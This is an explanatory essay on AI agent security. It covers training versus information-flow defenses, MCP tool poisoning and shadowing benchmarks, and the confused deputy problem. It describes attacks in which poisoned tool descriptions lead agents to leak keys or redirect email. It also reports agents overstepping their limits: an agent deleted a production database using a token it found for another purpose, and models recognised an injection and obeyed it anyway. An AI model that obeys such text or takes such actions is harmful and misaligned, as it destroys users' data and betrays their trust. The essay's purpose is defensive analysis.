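Results support this view more than they did a few years ago. *APPA* (2026), which proposes a defense of its own, leaves out the popular AgentDojo benchmark partly because leading models now resist all its stock attacks without help. Anthropic commissioned a test of three Claude models in its programming agent, and Willison reports that none of the 720 attacks succeeded. In that test, though, the models had help from a second model that reviewed their actions before they ran. The view is also reasonable because makers train models to treat tool results as information, so a model that obeys a tool result has not done what its maker intended.

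Role confusion fits the view that better design and training could reduce the problem. Ye and colleagues describe a flaw in how models represent text, and they ask what design and training would give a cleaner separation. Willison reads their paper as confirming that models cannot tell privileged text from untrusted text, but the paper shows only that several models do it badly.

The opposing case comes mainly from computer security. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that engineers build secure systems on parts that behave the same way every time. For example, many processors can mark an area of memory so that nothing stored there will run as a program, and other protections depend on that rule always holding. A model that has learned never to do something may still do it, with a probability that depends on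 the input. If it makes the right decision 99% of the time, an attacker can look for inputs that produce the wrong one. In a large contest cited in *Bounded Agents* (2026), all 13 leading models complied with an attack at least some of the time. Willison accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but he still would not deploy an agent where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

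Christodorescu and colleagues make a second argument that would apply even to a model with no measurable error rate. Users want agents to follow some of the instructions they find. If someone asks an agent to summarize an issue on a software project's website, and the page says that the issue depends on another one, a good agent may read and summarize both. Tool documentation is also meant to change what an agent does. The researchers compare this to programs that load new code while they run, such as a web browser opening a page. Browsers manage the risk by checking where the code came from and restricting what it can reach, but agents don't yet have a dependable way to do either. Whether users would want an agent to follow a new instruction depends on who wrote it and how far it moves the agent from its task.

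This second argument seems to me the stronger one, because it would still hold if training improved. The two sides are partly describing different failures. Better training can make it rarer, perhaps very rare, for a model to mistake a stranger's sentence for the user's. But when Monid's validator returned a message listing the values a field would accept, the agent was right to follow it, and that message reached the model in the same way as Alibaba Cloud's. The difference lay in what the users wanted, which neither message recorded and which a model could not learn by getting better at recognizing sources.

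### Plans that untrusted text cannot change

David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, an agent reading an email from a stranger should be able to do only what its owner would let the stranger do. Several research groups have built this idea into the software around the model using information-flow control, which labels data by secrecy or trust and blocks flows that break a stated rule.

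The designs build on Willison's earlier Dual LLM pattern. A planner model can call tools but does not read untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools. The software stores untrusted material in named variables, and the planner can pass a variable from one tool to the next without seeing its contents.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, has the planner write its whole plan as a program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the program is in a restricted form of Python, and that CaMeL checks each tool call according to where its data came from. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its source and blocks a call if data from the wrong source would reach it. Since the planner finishes the plan without seeing any tool results, text in those results can't add a step. For the same reason, CaMeL is unsuited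 to tasks where the agent has to read something before it can know what to do next.

Such defenses can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 AgentDojo banking tasks (37.5%) with each of two models when its policy checks were on. A rival agent introduced in the paper completed about twice as many. That comparison could be biased toward the paper's own agent, but the paper also reports a similar drop in an unrelated system, which completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks with its checks off and 8 with them on. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) gets completion rates close to CaMeL's from a single ordinary agent loop, without separating the planner from the part that carries out the plan, so that separation probably doesn't cause most of the drop.

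### Labels that travel with the data

Microsoft's Fides gives the planner more freedom. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. One records whether it is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Anything derived partly from untrusted text is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

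{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. One basic rule allows an action with real consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if untrusted text did not influence the decision. Another lets the agent send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule limits the damage an injection can do but does not stop the injection itself.

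Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. Fides puts the emails in a variable, and the planner asks the quarantined model to summarize them into a second variable. The planner then tells the messaging tool to send the second variable to the colleague. The policy allows this call because the decision to send and the choice of recipient both came from the user's request. A hostile email could still affect the quarantined model, for instance by making it produce an empty summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a stricter policy could also require the message's contents to be trusted.

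Some tasks depend on the content of the emails. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting proposed in them, the planner has to find out whether there is one. It can ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but an attacker can do very little with one bit, so a policy may let it through. For harder cases, the planner can open a variable and read the text directly. From then on, its whole context counts as untrusted, and the software blocks consequential actions.

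Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in four simulated workplaces. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. With checks on, none succeeded once the researchers discounted a few cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | Fides, no checks | Fides, checks on |
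|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Simple average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

Replacing an unprotected agent with Fides, with its checks on, lowers task completion by about 34 percentage points. Roughly 24 of those points are lost before the software blocks anything, because GPT-4o was bad at working with variables and mixed up their names or opened untrusted text it did not need. A better model recovers part of this loss, as completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% with OpenAI's o1.

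The other 10 points or so are lost because of the rule itself. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the rule is meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended behavior, but a user who wanted the bill paid might disagree.

### What the price depends on

The Microsoft group later argued that comparisons like this one are unfair to the protected agents. An unprotected agent scores high because it acts without approval, whereas real products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before many consequential actions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the tasks that agents could finish without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of the tasks without approval.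 Fides, which has to ask only when a call breaks the policy, finished 50.1%.

The paper's own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It runs on top of Fides, but tells the planner the rules and labels so that the planner can work around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions.

These figures assume that a user would stop every malicious call. Kolluri and colleagues had no users in their experiment; they counted the calls that would have needed approval. An Anthropic study that Willison describes casts doubt on that assumption. Researchers slipped one clearly dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% refused it. People might pay more attention if the agent asked them less often, but neither study measured that.

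The choice of policy also greatly affects how many tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced the Fides policy in a different system and completed 33.2% of AgentDojo's tasks. A policy based on where each piece of data came from raised that to 62.5%. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded under either policy. In *Environment Steering* (2026), controls on data flow raised average task success by 12.7% over agents with no defense, although one model that was already nearly perfect lost some safe actions.

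A defense can raise the completion rate because hostile text also distracts agents from their work. In Kolluri and colleagues' test on simulated websites, injected instructions often confused unprotected agents. On one site, an agent running o1 completed 62.5% of its tasks without protection and 85.4% with Prudentia, which kept the instructions out of the planner's context. The tasks were simple, such as posting a comment, and never required the agent to read the hidden text. The protection may not lower the completion rate for tasks like these, but it lowers it most when the agent has to learn from a document what to do next, which will happen more often for some deployers than for others.

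### Labels on tools

A company with millions of documents may find it impractical to attach these labels to each one. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, proposes labeling the tools instead. In SAMOS, his system for the Model Context Protocol, the developer or deployer gives each tool two ratings of high or low, one for the secrecy of what it reads and one for the secrecy of the places it writes to. Every tool call goes through a gateway between the host and the servers, so neither the model nor the planner has to change.

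The SAMOS gateway records each session. Once the agent has read public material, where a stranger could have left instructions, the gateway blocks it from reading private data. Ntousakis illustrates this with a published attack through GitHub's MCP server, in which text in a public project led an agent to private files. SAMOS would block the agent's attempt to read the first private file.

The thesis evaluates SAMOS only on that one case. It does not measure how many ordinary tasks SAMOS would prevent, and the number could be large, since a programmer may well want an agent to read a public bug report and then fix the private code. Ntousakis suggests using a second agent in a separate session for work that needs both public and private material. Labeling tools is also awkward when a single tool reads both public and private files, because the developer has to split the tool or have it report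 the secrecy of each file as it goes. People have to write the labels by hand, and Ntousakis expects them to do so inconsistently.

None of the three designs would automatically have caught Alibaba Cloud's message. In Fides, for example, the outcome depends on how the deployer labels the provider's responses, and a deployer might reasonably label responses from a paid provider's official service as trusted. Fides also treats the developer's instructions and the user's messages as public by default, and the message requested the agent's instructions, among other things.

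All three designs also rely on the tools being trustworthy. Ntousakis assumes that they behave correctly, and Costa and colleagues include tool descriptions in the trusted part of the system. Kolluri and colleagues state that Fides, CaMeL and Prudentia offer no defense against instructions in a tool's description, which the planner must read before it can plan.

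## How can a tool's description misdirect an agent that never calls the tool?

A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so anyone who supplies a tool can add text to the model's context before the user has asked for anything. That text can change how the model uses other suppliers' tools, even if the agent never calls the tool the text describes.

### One list for all suppliers

The current Model Context Protocol specification (*Tools*, 2026) defines a tool's description as a "human-readable description of functionality". A person may read it when deciding whether to connect the tool. The model reads the same text to decide when to call the tool and what to put in each field, and it may treat any sentence there as an instruction.

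In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) traced how tool descriptions are handled by three programming assistants, Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, and by Anthropic's Claude Desktop. Each application isolates its servers in separate processes but merges all their tools into one list for the model. The model has to compare descriptions to choose a tool, so the description of one supplier's calculator is in its context when it fills in the recipient of an email using another supplier's tool.

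### Three problems disclosed in April 2025

A hostile supplier can put instructions to the model in a tool's description, an attack that the security company Invariant Labs named "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The researchers connected Cursor to a server with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read private files and pass their contents along in an extra field. When the user asked for a sum, the agent sent the server both the numbers and the files' contents, including a private login key.

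The agent called the poisoned tool in that demonstration, but did not need to in the second. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a hostile one that offered only addition. The addition tool's description included a claim that all email had to go to a certain address. When the user asked the agent to write to someone, it sent the message to the attacker's address instead and did not mention the change. Invariant Labs uses the term "tool shadowing" for cases where one supplier's tool description changes how the model uses another supplier's tool.

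The third problem is that a supplier can show the user a harmless description, wait for approval, and then replace it. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull and compares it to a trusted package in a public software library turning malicious in a later version. A supplier who also uses shadowing may never appear in the user's record of the session, which would list only calls to trusted tools. Willison linked these attacks to the confused deputy problem the same month.

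### A hostile part among sound ones

Tool shadowing only partly passes the test for an interface hazard. In the email demonstration, the email tool sent the message to the address it received, Cursor passed the tool descriptions to the model as the protocol intends, and the model followed the documentation for its tools. The developers of those three parts could each inspect their own work without finding the cause, so to them it is a failure of composition. But someone wrote the addition tool's description to do harm, and removing that tool would end the problem.

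In a closer example with no attacker, Li and Gao gave Cursor two servers that each had an email tool with the same name. Cursor ran the one that came first in its configuration file, whichever one the model chose. The specification recommends distinguishing such tools, for instance by prefixing each tool's name with a server identifier. Cursor added such a prefix but ignored it when calling the tool, which its developers acknowledged as a functional issue.

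That was a defect in Cursor, but the researchers also found five public servers whose descriptions direct the model to other tools by name. In one, the description of a tool that lists a user's emails directs the model to call a second tool, which clears messages the user has dealt with from the inbox. This is clear when only that server is connected, but if another supplier's tool has the same name, the agent may call the wrong one, even though neither supplier has made a mistake.

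### How often models obeyed in 2025

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of tool poisoning, *MCPTox*, using 353 tools from 45 real servers. For each of 1,348 cases, they added a poisoned description to a server's tool list, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded the calls it produced. An attack succeeded only if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the poisoned description's instructions. Calling the poisoned tool counted as a failed attack, so the benchmark measures misdirection by a tool that the agent never calls.

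Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8% of the time with OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed one field in a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often (46.7%). Wang and colleagues think these attacks are harder to notice because the call still matches the user's request. Even the most cautious model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks usually failed because the model ignored the instruction in the tool's description.

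The researchers also took instructions that an older benchmark hides in tool results and put them in tool descriptions instead. These almost never worked on the one model they tested. A model's resistance to injected tool results is therefore poor evidence of its resistance to poisoned descriptions, and a developer needs to test both.

Li and Gao tested finished applications with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each available combination of application and model five times. Shadowing worked in most of the combinations that used Cursor, Windsurf or Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call, but at other times it displayed a refusal and made the call anyway. Five runs per combination are enough to show that an attack is possible, but too few to estimate how often it would succeed.

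Hostile descriptions seemed to be rare among public servers. Li and Gao collected 67,057 server listings from six registries, the catalogs where people find servers, and scanned the listings from four. They found suspicious descriptions on only 18 servers, most of them demonstrations. Their scanner looked for particular phrases and labels, so it would have missed subtler text. A study of 1,899 open-source servers, cited by Huang and colleagues, found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. The estimates differ so much that the studies probably used different definitions of a hostile description.

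### Does the application or the model make the difference?

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven applications in November 2025, using four poisoned tool descriptions. These were meant to make the agent read private files, log every tool call, show a disguised link, or run a program from the internet. They did not test whether a description could alter a call to another supplier's tool.

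Cursor failed all four tests and Cline failed one. The other five applications had no outright failures, but each let at least one attack partly succeed. The paper's conclusion reports a 0% attack success rate for Claude Desktop, one of these five, although the paper's results list one partial success. Five of the seven applications did not check descriptions at all, and the other two checked them only in part.

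Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their experiment can't establish this, because the applications did not all run the same model. Cursor used its default mix of models, while most of the others ran a version of Claude. The paper also attributes several of the successful defenses to the model refusing.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, separated the model's influence from the framework's by running the same 18 models through 11 frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and through a direct connection with no framework. In July 2026 they tried 45 attack scenarios on each combination. The agent had working tools for files and web requests, a planted secret to protect, and a connection to a hostile server. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid trials, but the rate varied greatly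 by model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The frameworks differed much less. Nine of the 12 configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none inspected the descriptions. Two had lower rates for incidental reasons. Pydantic AI (16.6%) does not load two tools with the same name, which stopped the attacks that copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call specified in a poisoned description. These results show that a developer can't expect the framework to make up for a susceptible model. They don't refute Huang and colleagues, since finished applications add approval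 screens and warnings that a framework may lack.

Anthropic's newest models did far better than its previous generation, but Mistral Large 3 did much worse than Mistral Large 2, so newer models were not always safer. The two benchmarks also can't be combined to show a trend. DeepSeek-R1 obeyed 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% here, and a gap that large must come at least partly from differences in the tests or in the version of the model. Shaikh and Montaruli also based their scenarios on published attacks, so some models may have seen similar ones in training.

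The results also depend on how success is defined. The planted secret reached the researchers' collection point in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. Most of the others counted as successes because the agent issued a call, often to a tool on the hostile server that only recorded it. A real attacker's tool could have passed the data on, so the 255 cases understate the danger, but in many of the 2,113 attacks nothing left the computer. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) raises the related concern that even a fully reproducible test can report an outcome defined partly by the label its designers gave the attack.

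Models sometimes carried out an attack even after recognizing it. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call. Li and Gao had observed similar behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which identified the instructions as abnormal but concluded that it was better to proceed.

### What the user sees

The model receives the full description of every tool, but the user often sees much less. Some applications list only each server's name and whether it is connected, while others show the tools and their descriptions. The applications that Li and Gao tested ask the user to confirm each call unless automatic approval is on, but all except Cline hide the call's details by default. In the shadowing test, users saw that the agent had sent an email but not who had received it.

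Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every value in a call, but the user had to scroll sideways to see long ones. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes an "approval-view fidelity gap", in which the text a person approves differs from the text the model receives.

The specification recommends that applications show which tools the model can use, ask for confirmation, and display a call's inputs before sending them. Displaying the inputs matters most for shadowing, because the tool's name is correct and only the input is wrong. All three measures are recommendations, so an application can hide an input such as the recipient and still conform to the protocol.

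### What the specification says about trust

The July 2026 specification's one firm rule about metadata is that applications must treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are optional labels, such as a claim that a tool only reads data, and the specification lists them separately from the description. The November 2025 overview was worded more broadly, covering "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations". But even an application that distrusts a description has to show it to the model for the model to use the tool.

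The specification also allows a server to change its list of tools over time. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list is no longer allowed to vary between connections, which removes one source of inconsistency among servers that follow the rules. A server that changes its list should notify the applications that have asked to be told, but a hostile supplier has no reason to do so.

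Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem of changed descriptions to the maintainers of MCP's development kit, who rejected the report and replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". The maintainers are right not to rely on such a notification, but a user can't review a call properly when the application hides its details.

### Signatures, scans and separation

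Invariant Labs recommended that applications store a fingerprint of each approved description, which is a short code that changes if the text does, and check it before using the tool. Huang and colleagues proposed adding a cryptographic signature to identify the supplier and requiring suppliers to register a tool again after any change. These measures would expose a description that changed after approval, but they don't help if it was harmful from the start, because an attacker can sign a harmful description as easily as a harmless one.

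A signed description also does not cover what the tool later returns. In Li and Gao's tests, hostile text in a tool's error message worked more often than hostile text in its description, and the applications did not show users the error message.

Registries could check servers before listing them, but they first need to know who controls each server. Li and Gao found 212 listings whose owners had deleted their accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 304 whose owners had renamed their accounts. In both cases, a stranger could register the old account name and take over the listing.

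Scanning descriptions is only a partial defense. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine mentioned another tool from the same server, as useful documentation often does. The attacks it missed either used different wording or put their instructions outside the description.

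Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, comparing each call with the user's request before running it. This would work well for catching a changed recipient, since the user has named the right one, but it is harder when the user leaves the details to the agent.

Invariant Labs also called for stricter boundaries between servers. Shadowing could not work if the model were unable to see one server's descriptions while using another's tools. Adding a server identifier to each tool's name does not achieve this, because the model still reads all the descriptions together. But full separation would also remove much of the reason for connecting several servers to one agent, which is to let the agent choose among their tools and combine them in a single task.

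## How can every permission check pass and the action still be unauthorized?

A permission check compares a request with a record of what an account or program may do. The check can pass even when nobody entitled to the action has asked for it. Programmers ran into this problem in the 1970s, and their standard example is a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run.

### A compiler with two sources of authority

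Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how Tymshare, a company whose customers shared its computers, lost its billing records. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

Customers could run the company's compiler and name a file where it should put debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and saved them in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it a license to write to any file in SYSX.

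Tymshare kept its billing records in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging information. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had a license to write to that directory and let it overwrite the records.

Every check passed because the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, which allowed it to change the billing file even though the customer had no right to. The compiler had authority from its license to save statistics and from the customer to save the customer's output, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a particular file.

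Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but users with legitimate access to SYSX might want it there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then programmers would have to change the compiler for each new sensitive file. Hardy argues that the debugging output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its license.

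Tymshare's first remedy let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would then fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some authorities covered things other than files.

Hardy prefers capabilities, which both identify a file and give permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, so a customer without a capability for the billing file couldn't direct the compiler to it. Hardy had an interest in this remedy because he worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on the same principle, but his explanation of the failure does not depend on the remedy.

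### What a credential leaves out

An agent is in a similar position to the compiler. It acts with a credential from its user or deployer, but many people may have written the text that shapes its actions. This can produce a permission mismatch, a gap between what the credential allows and what the user meant to authorize. The user asks for one task, while the credential covers everything the account is allowed to do, often for months. A service, like the calendar server described earlier, can check the credential but not the task.

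OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The company might allow payments to that vendor, and the amount might be within the agent's limit. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would recognize a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals.

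Hardy's remedy would help only partly. A capability can identify exactly one file, but paying an approved vendor may be the same operation whether the payment settles an invoice or renews a contract. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments. Someone then has to define the task precisely enough for software to enforce the limit.

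An agent is also harder to fix than the compiler. Programmers could change the compiler to specify whose authority it was using, because different parts of its code wrote the statistics and the debugging output. A model chooses each action based on everything in its context, so the action may not come from any one person's request.

### One token for public and private projects

GitHub stores code in projects called repositories. If a repository is public, anyone with an account can post a bug report or request, called an issue, and anyone can read the proposed code changes, called pull requests. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent post issues and propose or read changes with the user's access token.

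In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* demonstrated a leak through this server. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, then posted an issue on the public repository with instructions for an agent. Acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude Opus 4 to look at the issues there "and address them".

The agent read the issue and followed its instructions. It read the private repositories and put some of what it found into a pull request on the Pacman repository. The published information included the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

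Every step was permitted. GitHub lets strangers post issues on public repositories, and the owner's token allowed the agent to read the private repositories and open the pull request. The owner had asked the agent to act on the issues. Publishing private information was not part of that request, but the token did not record that limit.

Newer models resist injected text much better than those of May 2025, so the demonstration is poor evidence of how often a current agent would do this. But the token still permits the same actions, whichever model the agent uses.

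### Was the token the mistake?

Invariant Labs said the problem lay in the architecture of the whole agent system, not in the server's code, and that GitHub alone could not solve it by changing the server. In the same post, the company promoted its own security products as part of the solution.

The flyingpenguin blog post *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* (RBAC is role-based access control) disagrees, arguing that the "critical vulnerability" was a configuration error. GitHub already offered fine-grained tokens, and one limited to the repositories the agent needed would have prevented the leak. The post adds that the user must also have switched off the confirmation prompts or clicked through them.

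The rebuttal is right about this demonstration. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* confirms that a user can limit a fine-grained token to specific repositories. With a token for the Pacman repository alone, the agent could not have read a private one, however the model responded to the issue. The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Invariant Labs also recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, but objects that tokens are too rigid.

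That objection has some force. The user has to choose the repositories when creating the token, usually before knowing what tasks the agent will get. For someone who works on ten repositories, creating one token that covers them all is much easier than switching between tokens. Each fine-grained token also covers only one owner's resources, so a programmer who works on both personal and company projects needs at least two. GitHub acknowledges that these tokens still lack some features of the older, broader kind. In its setup instructions for the GitHub MCP server, it tells users to enable the permissions they "feel comfortable granting", which depends on how much they trust the tool rather than on any particular task.

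Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits the agent to one repository per session, whatever the token allows. This saves the user from creating a token for each repository, but, like SAMOS, it stops an agent from reading a public bug report and then fixing private code. Even the narrowest token for that job covers both repositories, which makes the leak possible again. GitHub's documentation describes limits by owner, repository and type of permission, but none of these can express the rule that private code may inform the fix but must not appear in public.

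Invariant Labs' claim that GitHub could not solve the problem alone has held up less well. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) described a "Lockdown mode" for its server. In this mode, the tools that read issues and pull requests on public repositories return an error if the author lacks push access (permission to change the code), and the tools that read comments omit those by people without it. Lockdown mode would have kept a stranger's issue out of the agent's context. It works because GitHub records who wrote each issue and what access that person has.

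However, the user has to turn Lockdown mode on, and it also blocks honest bug reports from strangers. GitHub can prevent this leak on its own server, but only by making the agent much less useful to owners who want it to handle the public's reports.

### Dangerous combinations

In the GitHub case, no single permission was alarming. The danger came from having several of them together, so someone reviewing each permission separately would miss it.

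Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them and sends the private data out. Willison argues that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding having all three abilities together. That is difficult because many tools can send data out, including any that loads an image from the web or gives the user a link to click.

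Willison had worried mainly about users who connect several servers, each with one of the three abilities. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, he points out that GitHub's server had all three, so a user got the full combination by connecting just one server from a reputable company.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

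- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes altering and deleting data as well as sending it. If a task needs all three properties, Meta advises developers to have a person approve the agent's actions or to find another reliable way to check them.

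Meta's example is an assistant that reads and answers email. The developer can restrict it to messages from trusted senders, remove its access to sensitive data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The GitHub remedies work the same way. Lockdown mode removes most of the untrusted input, and a token limited to the public repository removes access to private data. A token that can't open pull requests would block the route this leak took. Each option has a drawback for the user, and Meta presents its rule partly as a way to compare these drawbacks.

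The rule applies to what an agent can do at one time, so an agent may sometimes change configuration during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to internal systems, then lose its ability to communicate before gaining that access. It must lose that ability because hostile text from the web may still be in its context.

Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or against excessive privileges. It also warns that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

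### A database deleted without an attacker

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page), Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day.

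Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing. It ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do so, it looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. In nine seconds, a single request using the token deleted the production volume and the backups stored with it.

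Crane's customers had no record of who was arriving the next morning to collect cars. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*: the request carried a valid token, and "our API honored it", as it would have for a person's command or an automated script. Railway had designed the API for callers who wrote their scripts in advance and knew what the scripts were for. Its dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but deletions through the API took effect immediately.

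Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about Railway's tokens. Crane says every token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power. Abdelwahab says that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and that Crane's token covered his whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

Both men may be partly right. Crane could have chosen a better token, but perhaps not one that fitted the job. The narrower tokens limit where a request can take effect, but Abdelwahab does not describe any token limited to managing domains, so a token for one project might still have let the agent delete that project's volume. Railway also supports OAuth, which lets users grant specific permissions to outside applications, but he presents it as a way for other companies' products to act for a user.

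The model was also at fault, so this is not purely an interface hazard. Crane says the agent had rules against destructive actions the user had not requested. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but nobody disputes that the agent used a token meant for another purpose to make an unwanted deletion.

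Neither account mentions hostile text. An agent that can access and change sensitive systems but receives no untrusted input satisfies Meta's rule and can still do this much damage.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to backup deletions. This gives users time to reverse a deletion without Railway having to know whether anyone authorized it. The same approach would not have helped in the GitHub case, because nobody can reliably take back information that strangers may already have read.

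### Does asking the user close the gap?

Only the user knows what they wanted, so it seems natural for the agent to ask before it acts, but this works only if the user examines each request and can tell what the action would do.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), an engineer who writes as alexeyondata describes watching an agent work in February and letting it continue. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to set up a website with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services. Terraform records what it manages in a state file, which he had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform began creating duplicates of existing services. He stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

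Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of services. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, and he did not notice. It then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command, explaining that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to him, so he did not stop it. But the old file listed the live services behind his online courses, so Terraform removed them, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon, which hosted the services, restored the database a day later.

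He blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent, and he now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. But the command's effect depended on which state file was in place, so he could have read the agent's announcement carefully and still approved the command.

Most users probably read less carefully than that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Most of those requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But many users have also reduced or removed the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Although this is evidently common, flyingpenguin treats it as reckless behavior that the GitHub attack depended on.

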